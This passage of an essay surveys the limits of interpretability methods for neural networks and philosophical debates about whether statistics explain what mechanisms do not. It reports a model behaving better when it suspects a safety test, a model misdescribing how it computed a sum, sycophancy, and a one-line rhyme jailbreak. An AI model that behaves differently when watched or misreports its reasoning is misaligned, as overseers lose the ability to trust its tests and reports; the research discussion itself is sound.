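In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the "clock" and "pizza" methods are versions of one more general method. On their account, each unit responds to a set of numbers that are close together on some circle, and the network finds the answer where many such sets overlap. They also describe an earlier attempt to unify the networks' methods across several mathematical tasks, which later researchers refuted by analyzing the internals of networks trained under identical conditions.

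Researchers can also miss structure by describing the network in the wrong terms. One group studying modular multiplication reported that networks use all the possible circles, with no simple pattern. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the pattern appears when one replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

These corrections changed none of the predicted answers. An incomplete explanation of the modular addition network was enough to predict its outputs, because the task is simple and the network does it almost perfectly. Nobody has described everything a language model is supposed to do, let alone where it goes wrong.

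### How an attribution graph explains one answer

Researchers studying language models have mostly turned to explaining one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known method, the attribution graph, which is a diagram of which internal features influenced which others as the model processed a prompt and predicted the next token.

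The model's own units make poor building blocks for such a diagram because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity. Researchers therefore first train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. The transcoder has many more units than those layers, and its training allows only a few to be active at once, which makes each unit more likely to stand for one recognisable feature.

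The researchers then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. In a small 18-layer research model, this replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, for the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original layers. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each position draws on. With these changes, the replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

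With the attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes, and the graph has an arrow for each contribution. Suppose a feature for "say Austin" receives 3 units from a feature for "Texas", 2 from one for "say a capital" and 1 from an error node. The graph then accounts for five sixths of the feature's input, and the remaining sixth comes from something the transcoder failed to capture. The researchers remove the weakest arrows, group similar features and label the groups by hand.

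An attribution graph gives researchers a hypothesis about how a model produces an answer, which they test on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, the model first activates features for Texas and then combines them with features for naming a capital. If so, replacing the Texas features with California ones should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did when the researchers tried it.

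"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the total, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which was not how it had computed the sum.

#### How much the graphs cover

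Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They invented the method, chose the prompts and judged the results, so this figure isn't an estimate for the prompts that users send. They also warned that even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some computation is missing from every graph of this kind. The error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder didn't learn, and nobody can interpret them. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), a follow-up from Anthropic, extends the method to attention patterns by breaking each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

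A more basic limit is that each graph describes only one prompt. The Dallas graph gives good reason to expect similar steps for Houston, but it doesn't show how often the model fails on questions about capitals. Estimating that rate from graphs of a sample of questions would again be statistical inference, and running the model on the sample would take much less work.

### Testing a circuit on many prompts

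Other researchers look for a circuit that carries out a whole task, which they can test only statistically, on a sample of prompts.

Subject-verb agreement is a common example. A model should prefer singular verbs after "The book on the table" and plural verbs after "The books on the table". Suppose changing "books" to "book" raises the model's preference for singular verbs by 1.0. To test a circuit, researchers let only that part of the network respond to the change and hold the rest at the activations from the original sentence. If the preference now rises by 0.8, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.8 on this pair of sentences, compared with 1 for a perfect circuit.

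An average over many such pairs can look good even when some individual scores are very poor. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sentence for which a circuit of 31 connections missed the right score by 0.27, but adding more connections increased the miss to around 80. They argue that this is mostly harmless, because the score is calculated by dividing by the full model's response. For some sentences that response is close to zero, so even a small absolute error produces a very large miss.

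Researchers also use a sample of prompts to find the circuit. They estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average these scores across prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it would change with different data.

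One study tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on three standard tasks: grammatical agreement, working out which of two people in a sentence received something, and naming a year later than a given one. For each task, the researchers made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They used each dataset to search again for the model's circuit for that task.

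The overlap between two circuits here means the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. On average, a circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. Both figures are reasons to doubt a claim to have found "the" circuit for a task.

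The circuit found also depended on the choice of method. For the task about years, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on one of the Llama models. Six of the resulting circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, but one of those six had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. Researchers therefore can't use task error to decide which of the six to believe.

The approximations that make the search feasible cause only some of the variation. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects of connections in GPT-2 exactly, an effect still typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. All three models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2.

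#### Different wordings, different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher showed that a better way of scoring connections reduces the instability caused by resampling, but not the instability caused by changes in wording. In GPT-2, the prompts for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between groups.

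This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues' results, in which paraphrasing the prompts changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.80. But they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, and they averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for every prompt. Averaging over both groups would combine two mechanisms into one circuit, which might look quite stable.

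A circuit identified on one sentence may not predict how a model will behave on another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher identified a circuit as encouraging plural verbs in one sentence, but when they used it to encourage plural verbs in another, the model became more likely to choose singular ones. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

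That claim goes somewhat further than the evidence. An endless number of templates could share a limited number of circuits, and in their clearest example a whole collection of templates used only two. A researcher could perhaps find all the circuits that matter, but at present she could check whether she had finished only by trying more templates and seeing if a new circuit turned up. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, observes that there is no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

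### Many explanations for one small network

More data would not always settle which explanation is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if perfect data would determine it uniquely. In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability's usual standards are enough to single out one explanation even when researchers can check everything.

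The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. This function can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The question is which one the network uses, and where in the network it does so.

The researchers first listed all 85 circuits, the parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its units as simple logical steps that fit the activations, or more than 45,000 in total. They then started from an algorithm and searched for units that behave like its steps, even when someone changes the units' values. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms that a network of this depth could implement, and both fitted perfectly, in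 a total of 159 places.

The median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

One can object that "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so the units can be interpreted in very many ways, whereas language models must handle much more varied inputs. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that task is easy too. They accept that the problem could shrink in large models and ask anyone who thinks so to show why.

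Having many circuits to choose from may not matter for prediction. All 85 give the right answer on all four inputs, so choosing the "wrong" one would never cause a wrong prediction on those inputs. Méloux and colleagues mention, as a defensible position, that an explanation could be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. The choice starts to matter when inputs or weights change in untested ways, because two explanations that have agreed on everything so far can then lead to different predictions.

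### Forecasts from explanations

Since different explanations can pass the same tests, some researchers score an explanation by how well it predicts new data. OpenAI researchers did this on a large scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They showed GPT-4 passages of text with the activations of one unit in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, and asked for a short explanation of what the unit responds to. Then they gave GPT-4 only the explanation and new passages, and had it predict the unit's activation at each token. The score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

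They did this for all 307,200 units in the model's MLP layers. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. This is partly because no short phrase fits a polysemantic unit, so later work moved to features such as those in a transcoder. But even a perfect prediction of one unit's activation would not be enough to predict the model's answer, which also depends on all the other units.

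### Forecasts from raw weights

Researchers have recently begun letting language models read a network's weights directly. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, describes a report by Takehi and colleagues on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. They report that Astra looked at a small network's weights and named the game it had learned to play, and that it raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Astra could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter users and agree with them) from the weights alone, but it could once it was able to inspect the models' attention patterns.

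Ahmed tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, under stricter conditions. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude every weight as plain text. Claude had no tools, so it couldn't run the network. It also had to work out what the images showed, because the prompt didn't include that information.

At first it seemed to do well on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles, identifying the dataset with 90% and 92% confidence. It had detected that the final weights divide the ten outputs into groups of four and six, which match the vehicles and animals in the dataset's standard order.

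Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which doesn't change how the network works. Claude found the group of four in its new place. But it still assigned names by the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. It mistook the outputs for cars and trucks for those for deer and horses. When Ahmed instead shuffled the weights at random, destroying whatever the network had learned, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence.

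Less familiar data caused worse mistakes. One network classified satellite images of land with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude was 70% confident that the network recognised animals, and labelled its output for trees as "frog". Claude had correctly found that a feature sensitive to green favoured that output, but then relied on memory to decide what the output meant.

Claude's arithmetic was much better than its interpretations. From the weights of one network, it correctly worked out that training had stopped after about three updates. Ahmed concludes that Claude reads simple statistics near a network's input and output and relies on famous datasets for the rest.

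This evidence is tentative, since Ahmed ran most conditions only once and never asked Claude to compute an output for a specific input. Following 125,000 weights by hand within a single answer may also be too much for any reader. But the renumbering test is good, because a correct answer about a familiar network could come from the weights or from what the reader already expects, and renumbering separates the two.

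Language models do better with training and tools. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, a system in which researchers train a language model to read weights and let it use ordinary code for some calculations. The system reportedly reaches up to 99% accuracy in simulating small transformers it hadn't seen before. This result is impressive, but it demonstrates simulation ability rather than structural explanation.

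### Full or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a network's mechanism, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which seeks methods that help with particular safety problems.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the modular-addition network, moved from the ambitious camp to the pragmatic one during 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), the team wrote that progress towards full reverse engineering, including their own, had disappointed them. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments. The team also argued that researchers can easily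 fool themselves with explanations that merely sound right. They proposed choosing a concrete task with a measurable result, trying simple methods first and keeping a complicated one only if it does better.

The team had a similar result earlier in 2025, when it used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into readable features much as transcoders do, to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations worked better, including on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

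One of the team's examples of success concerns evaluation awareness. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model behaved very well in safety tests but often wrote that it might be in one. When researchers suppressed directions in the activations associated with evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and the researchers discovered this by changing its activations, even though they understood only a small part of its mechanism. However, suppressing a direction can also have other effects on the model, so users would not necessarily see the higher rates of misbehavior.

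One reason to aim for a complete explanation of a network, according to Yip and colleagues, is that unexpected behaviour can go undetected in any part left unexplained. A probe for deception detects the kinds of deception its makers had examples of, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover everything else as well. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, responds to growing pessimism about this goal. Gao thinks that real understanding is more likely to carry over to future models and new situations than a method tuned to today's problems. He also points to steady progress towards simpler circuits that pass stricter tests, including his team's work on language models trained so that most of their weights are zero.

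Those models do have smaller circuits, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that they still use different circuits for different wordings of one task. As the share of zero weights grew, those circuits overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean only that the model uses the same few units for everything. These models are also built to be readable, so an explanation of one doesn't explain the models that people already use.

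The pragmatists have the stronger argument about the next few years. Nobody has explained a widely used language model nearly as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained a network trained on modular addition, and the best graphs explain single answers, some of the time. The ambitious side is right that partial methods can't give the structural explanation that the argument for redundancy needs. Partial methods also have to be evaluated statistically. A probe is useful if it catches most harmful requests and flags few harmless ones, and both are rates over an input distribution.

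## Whether statistics explain what the mechanism does not

Suppose researchers could explain every answer a language model gives from its weights, so they never needed to sample runs to make predictions. The last premise of the argument for redundancy is that a failure rate would then explain nothing that the mechanism doesn't.

The 20-bit toy network is a good test because its owner already understands it completely. It wrongly outputs "yes" whenever the first ten bits of its input are all 1. Suppose she runs a million random inputs and counts 981 failures. She could explain this count by showing that exactly 981 of the inputs begin with ten 1s. Or she could point out that each input had a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing, so about 98% of lists of a million random inputs would produce between 900 and 1,050 failures. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the second kind of explanation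 adds anything to the first.

### Putnam's peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known example in 1975. A rigid board has a square hole, 1 inch on each side, and a round hole, 1 inch across. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could derive this from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board and the forces between them. Putnam thought the real explanation is geometrical. The peg is narrower than the square hole, but its diagonal of about 1.33 inches is too wide for the round one.

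Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, sets out Putnam's argument in order to criticise it. In outline, it is:

1. The peg would behave in the same way if it consisted of different particles, as long as its size, shape and rigidity stayed the same.
2. A good explanation leaves out whatever makes no difference to the result.
3. An account of the particles consists almost entirely of details that make no difference.

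Therefore the size, shape and rigidity explain the result, and the particles do not.

Philosophers call a property such as the peg's shape multiply realizable because many different arrangements of particles can have it. The toy network's behaviour is multiply realizable too. If its owner replaced the readable version with an MLP with 1,101 trained parameters that produces the same table, the network would still fail only when the first ten bits are all 1. On Putnam's view, that statement explains the failures, but a printout of the parameters doesn't.

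Sober replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. He compares the particle account with a bad explanation, that the peg fits through the square hole because it is green. Unlike the particles, the colour had no effect on what happened. Yet the peg would still have gone through if either its colour or its particles had been different, so this can't be what makes something irrelevant. The reverse test is impossible, because nobody can change the peg's shape while leaving every particle where it was. Sober also uses the example of smoking. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, the chemistry of one smoker's brand still helps to explain why that person got cancer, even though another smoker got cancer from something else. Ross later objects that Sober's set-up misses important aspects of multiple realizability, which she links to a common kind of causal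 complexity in biology that causes problems for explanations in terms of small parts.

Putnam had anticipated part of this. He didn't mind whether people called the particle account a terrible explanation or no explanation at all. He held that more general explanations are objectively better, because scientists look for laws. Sober answers that scientists also look for laws about small parts and laws that connect those parts to large-scale behaviour.

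The more general explanation isn't always the higher-level one. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* compares two explanations of a computer error. A glitch in a program affects every computer that runs it, whatever the hardware. Vibration affects a piece of hardware whatever program it runs, and examining only the program will never reveal it. Language models have both kinds of fault: a mistake learned in training stays with a model on any machine, while rounding in GPU kernels changes the answers of otherwise unrelated models.

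Putnam's conclusion may not depend on generality. Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, imagines a sphere that moves in a straight line without spinning. One set of equations describes its position. Another adds an equation for its spin and sets the spin to zero. Both sets apply to exactly the same spheres, so neither is more general, but only the first leaves out the spin, which is irrelevant to the position. Likewise, an explanation of the peg in terms of lengths and rigidity alone would leave out irrelevant facts about chemical bonds even if pegs could be made of only one material. This version suits neural networks better than Putnam's because people usually want to explain the behaviour of one network with one set of weights, and they can justify leaving out most of the details without imagining other weights.

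Sober seems right that the particles explain what happens to the peg, and Haug seems right that the geometrical explanation includes less irrelevant detail. But the shape of a peg and the rule about ten bits aren't statistics. Haug also uses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel that is closer to a statistical explanation, in which a fox has eaten a rabbit. A biologist could explain this by the two animals' movements and reaction times, or by the large number of foxes in the area. If there are many foxes, a rabbit that escaped from one would probably have met another. The number of foxes therefore explains why the rabbit was likely to be eaten, but not why this fox caught it at that moment.

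The two explanations of the 981 failures differ in the same way. Going through the list explains why there were 981 failures and not 980, which the probability of 1/1,024 can't do. But if the list had contained 5,000 failures, the owner could have followed the same procedure without learning that the result was astonishing. To explain why the number was close to 977, she has to say something about the other lists she could have drawn.

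### Dennett's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a similar problem about people. Suppose Martians were such good physicists that they could predict all human behaviour without attributing beliefs or wishes to anyone. That might seem to show that attributing beliefs is only a convenience for creatures who can't do the physics.

Dennett replies in *The intentional stance* that the Martians would be missing something. They predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have worded the order differently, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have reacted in almost the same way. Dennett argues that if the Martians don't see this, they have failed to see a real pattern in the world.

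He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both hear Mrs Gardner answer the phone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating the motion of every object involved, including the braking at an intersection five miles away that prevents a collision with another car. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

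Dennett argues that perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a complete understanding, because someone could predict each event separately without noticing that many physically different events have the same effect on what happens next. He holds that this similarity is a fact about the world, whoever is observing it.

The best reply to Dennett is that the Martians could easily find out that the broker's wording makes no difference. If they can calculate what he will do, they can also calculate what would have happened if he had used different words, and they can repeat this for many wordings. So Dennett's argument works only against someone who predicts what actually happens and never considers the alternatives.

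Someone who can simulate a neural network can test it on as many altered inputs as she likes. She might find that it gives the same answer to 98% of the rewordings of a question. Knowing the mechanism is therefore enough to discover this pattern. But the pattern is a statistical description, and she understands the network better for having it.

### Patterns with noise

Another objection is that such patterns exist only for creatures who need them. People group events together because they can't track every particle, but the Martians can. On this view, what a describer leaves out depends on the describer's needs and is not evidence about the world.

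Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes that a set of data contains a real pattern if there is a shorter way to describe it than listing every item, whether or not anyone needs the shorter description or has found it.

He illustrates this with pictures made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. In one picture, each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, forming vertical bars, but some dots have the wrong colour. One can describe this picture by giving the rule and then the exceptions. Ten bits can identify any of the 900 dots, so if 1% are wrong, the nine exceptions take 90 bits. If 25% are wrong, listing them individually takes 2,250 bits, although the best possible code needs only about 730. If half are wrong, no description is shorter than the full list on average, and the pattern is gone.

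Dennett notes that people often don't care which dots in the picture are wrong. They can then describe it as bars with 25% noise, and two pictures with different wrong dots count as the same. A failure rate is a description of this kind. "Correct, except for 0.1% of answers" gives the pattern and the amount of noise, but not which answers are wrong.

A statistical description can be much shorter than the record it describes. Suppose a company records whether each of 10 million answers was right, using one bit per answer. If 0.1% are wrong, in no particular order, the best code could reduce the record to about 114,000 bits. Someone who wants only a typical record, rather than this exact one, can replace it with a single sentence. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a commentary on Dennett, argues more generally that randomness can't be compressed in a single signal but is easy to compress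 in a statistical ensemble, because one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin.

However, one person may find a pattern in what another treats as noise. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on a simple pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found some order in Jones's noise and predicts more accurately. Brown tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his predictions take so little work that he can make more bets.

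A network's owner who has the weights and all the inputs is an extreme version of Brown. She can predict every wrong answer, so for her there is no noise left. But her information is far longer than the 10-million-bit record of which answers were wrong. Ten million questions of 100 characters each take up about 8 billion bits, before counting the weights. Her information also describes much else, including the text of every answer.

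Dennett accepts that people choose between such patterns on practical grounds. The objection is therefore right that a describer's needs determine which pattern she uses, but the patterns exist regardless of her needs. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) criticizes Dennett's test, arguing that the way data scientists work undermines the idea that high-level models are compressed versions of low-level data.

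#### A deterministic world with chess players

Dennett also gives an example closer to a neural network, because all of its workings are visible. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, unchanged if exactly two were, and off otherwise. Anyone who knows the current grid can work out all later ones with certainty.

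Enthusiasts nevertheless describe the grid in terms of larger objects. Gliders are five-cell shapes that move diagonally across it, and eaters are shapes that can destroy a glider in four steps. Such parts can form a general-purpose computer on a grid of about 10¹³ cells, and that computer could play chess. Although the grid would look like a haze of dots to anyone unaware of this, an observer who knew the computer was playing chess could predict its next move by working out the best one, without tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

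The prediction might be wrong, since the program might play badly, or stray cells might drift into the machine and break it. Claims about gliders and chess moves therefore hold only "provided nothing gets in the way" or "usually", which is a rough statistic, even though the rule for single cells has no exceptions and involves no chance.

#### What counts as an error

A failure rate also depends on a standard for what counts as failure. Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but interpret it as carrying out different programs. Both think it sometimes makes mistakes, but they disagree about which outputs are mistakes. Dennett holds that no further fact about the machine could settle the disagreement.

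People usually agree on a network's task, so they rarely disagree this deeply. But the task comes from people, not from the weights. If a customer asks whether a shop is open on Sunday and the model answers "probably", one company might count this as a failure and another might not. A demon that knew the weights and every question could count how often the model says "probably". To count how often it fails, the demon would also need to know what people wanted from the answers.

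### The dispute over probability in evolution

The closest precedent for the argument about networks is a dispute among philosophers of biology. Evolutionary theory uses probabilities throughout. An organism's fitness is, roughly, its expected number of offspring, given its traits and environment. The actual number also depends on luck. On a standard approximation, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring than average has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. The other 98% of such mutations disappear despite being useful, most of them because their first few carriers happened to die early or have few young.

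Alexander Rosenberg held that an omniscient biologist would have no use for such a theory. His reasoning is very close to the argument for redundancy:

1. Every birth and death has physical causes, which a being with unlimited knowledge could trace.
2. The evolution of a population is nothing more than the births and deaths of its members.

Therefore that being could explain the whole of evolution without probabilities, which biologists need only because they know too little.

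Some philosophers rejected the first step. Brandon and Carson (1996), in *The Indeterministic Character of Evolutionary Theory*, argued that evolution is not deterministic. A quantum event might be unpredictable even with complete knowledge of the past, and it could cause a mutation that changes how a population evolves. They also cited experiments in which genetically identical plants grow differently in conditions as similar as botanists can make them, and saw no good reason to assume that every difference has a hidden cause.

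In *Is Indeterminism the Source of the Statistical Character of Evolutionary Theory?*, Graves, Horan and Rosenberg (1999) argued that the theory's probabilities reflect the limits of biologists' knowledge, not indeterminism. They held that the possibility of quantum effects sometimes reaching the level of organisms is irrelevant, and that botanists' methods don't assume that differences between plants lack causes.

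Something very like the experiment with identical plants has happened with a language model. The model gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, and researchers found that the hidden cause was the way the server batched its requests. The attitude of Graves, Horan and Rosenberg has therefore proved correct for digital networks, and nobody can defend statistical explanations of these networks by appealing to indeterminism.

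Sober's answer to Rosenberg, which doesn't depend on indeterminism, is that fitness is multiply realizable. One moth is fitter than another because of its colour, and one bacterium is fitter than another because it can break down a drug. These cases have nothing physical in common, but a biologist can use the same calculation to predict how fast each trait will tend to spread. In 1984, Sober argued on these grounds that one can't reduce general truths about fitness to physics. The omniscient biologist could give a true account of each of 1,000 useful mutations without saying what the accounts have in common, or why about 98% of the next 1,000 useful mutations will disappear as well.

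Rosenberg drew the opposite conclusion from multiple realizability, which he thought supports a kind of reductionism about fitness. He could also say that a being who already knew the next 1,000 stories would gain nothing from a percentage. But while the omniscient biologist doesn't need the percentage to predict anything, she still needs it to explain why such different histories lead to the same proportion.

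In 1993, Sober defended reductionism about single events but denied it for higher-level laws. By 1999, he thought multiple realizability was a poor argument against either kind of reductionism. His 1993 position fits the toy network well. The mechanism and the input fully explain any one failure, so mentioning a rate of 1/1,024 would add nothing. But the total number of failures is close to 977, and explaining that regularity requires mentioning how the inputs are distributed.

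### Regularities across networks

The regularities discussed so far concern many runs of one network. Researchers also find regularities across many networks, and these are a stronger reason to think that statistics explain something one network's mechanism can't.

Scaling laws, the most familiar statistical descriptions of neural networks, are formulas for how performance improves as developers use larger models, more data or more computing. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times as much computing then reduces the loss by about 11%, whether the developer starts from a small model or a large one. A researcher who understood every weight in one of these models would know why it has that loss. But the loss of one model is a single data point, which doesn't show how quickly loss falls with more computing or whether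 the two are related.

Statistics over random seeds are another example. Training usually starts from random weights, so training the same architecture on the same data with a different seed produces a different network. Suppose one network misreads double negatives, and researchers trace the mistake to a circuit that ignores the second "not". They have explained the mistake completely, but they still can't tell the developer whether training again with a new seed would be likely to remove it, because the faulty network's weights could be identical whether the mistake is common or rare across seeds. If 990 of 1,000 seeds lead to the same mistake, training again will almost certainly fail, and the cause probably lies in the data or the architecture. If only ten do, the mistake was an accident, and training again will almost certainly work.

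The argument from these examples is that:

1. A regularity across networks is a fact about many different settings of the weights.
2. Full knowledge of one network covers only one setting.
3. Nothing in one setting reveals how typical it is.

Therefore someone could completely explain one network and still have no explanation of the regularity.

Gao and Ganguli (2015) reached a similar view while thinking about brains in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*. They asked what neuroscientists would do next if they had measured everything about a neural circuit. They noted that researchers could already do this for artificial networks, down to every training example, but still lacked a meaningful understanding of them.

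Gao and Ganguli took their standard for understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman. By that standard, people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, can say a lot about how water will flow without running a simulation each time. Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to say that anyone understood a brain circuit if simulating it in full detail were the only way to predict behaviour.

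They also described a higher level of understanding, which concerns all the models that could have produced the same behaviour. One of their examples is the network of genes that controls how yeast cells divide. Biologists had worked out a simple model of it, and other researchers then developed methods to count and sample the networks that would do the same job. There were astronomically many, but only 3% were more robust than the one in real yeast, which is possible evidence that evolution favoured robustness. Studying the yeast network alone, however closely, could not have revealed this, because the evidence comes from comparing that network with hypothetical ones.

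Gao and Ganguli suggested asking the same question about artificial networks: which features do all the networks that can do a task share, and which vary from one to the next? The features that vary may be accidents of a particular network's training. The weights of the network that adds numbers modulo 113 show that it uses five particular circles, but not whether another seed would have led to the same ones or whether five is typical.

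The researchers in these examples studied the mechanisms of trained networks, but training is a mechanism too, and it can explain regularities across networks. The architecture, data, learning rule and seed together determine the final weights, so somebody who understood training well enough could explain why double negatives cause trouble for nearly every seed. This explanation wouldn't make statistics redundant, because "990 of 1,000 seeds" is a rate over a population of training runs. That rate depends on how people choose seeds and data, just as a single network's failure rate depends on how they choose questions.

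*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues for a theory of this kind, which its authors call learning mechanics. They want to derive it from the basic equations of training, and they expect it to describe coarse statistics of large networks and predict average behaviour, without worst-case guarantees. They argue that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and activation at every step. They see complexity as the obstacle, and think a theory, like a map, must leave out detail to be useful.

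They place scaling laws alongside the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke, as simple formulas found by measurement. Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Newton explained them by gravity. A developer can cite a scaling law to explain why a model trained with ten times the computing has an 11% lower loss, much as an astronomer could once cite Kepler's laws to explain the length of a year on Mars. In both cases, one can still ask why the law holds. So a statistical regularity may explain individual cases to some extent and still be something that a deeper theory should explain.

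Proponents of learning mechanics expect it to break down for many networks that are small, hand-built or otherwise special, and they consider this an acceptable trade-off for a simple picture of the rest. Like the average over random formulas, such a theory can't be used to determine whether a particular network is typical.

### Physics and biology as models for interpretability

That case for a theory expresses the hope that learning mechanics will become the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay by an advocate of the physical approach, draws the same contrast. Researchers who take the biological approach break a model down into features and circuits. The essay credits them with results that engineers can use, but criticises them for making things more complicated, because they produce millions of features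 that can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. Researchers who take the physical approach look for a few quantities that summarise the whole model, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. They dream of finding something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

A commenter on the essay objected that averaging over millions of parameters would miss the failures that matter most, such as someone getting past a leading model's safety training with a one-sentence rhyme. The commenter also thought that a summary quantity is valuable only if engineers can use it to steer the model predictably and with few resources.

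The objection is sound for averages, but not all statistical descriptions are averages. Jones and colleagues, for example, forecast rare behaviour using only the few riskiest queries in a sample. A better version of the objection is that researchers must choose their statistic with the failure in mind, which usually requires some idea of how the failure comes about.

Defenders of the physical style answer that people rely on bulk descriptions in other matters where lives are at stake. *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints* points out that nobody asks a bridge engineer to model every particle and prove that the bridge will hold. Its author hopes for results like those in the physics of disordered materials, where physicists can sometimes prove that distant parts affect a given region only through a few summary quantities.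 But the author calls the whole picture vague and possibly wrong, and doesn't believe in the specific model the essay describes.

Bridges are also an easier case than models, because people who write jailbreaks deliberately look for inputs that make a model fail, whereas nobody picks the arrangement of particles in a steel beam to make it break. Bulk properties explain why a bridge stands because almost every arrangement of particles consistent with them would hold the weight. Explaining a model's safety in the same way would require showing that almost every input, including those that hostile users would choose, leads to safe behaviour.

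### Mechanistic explanations already leave things out

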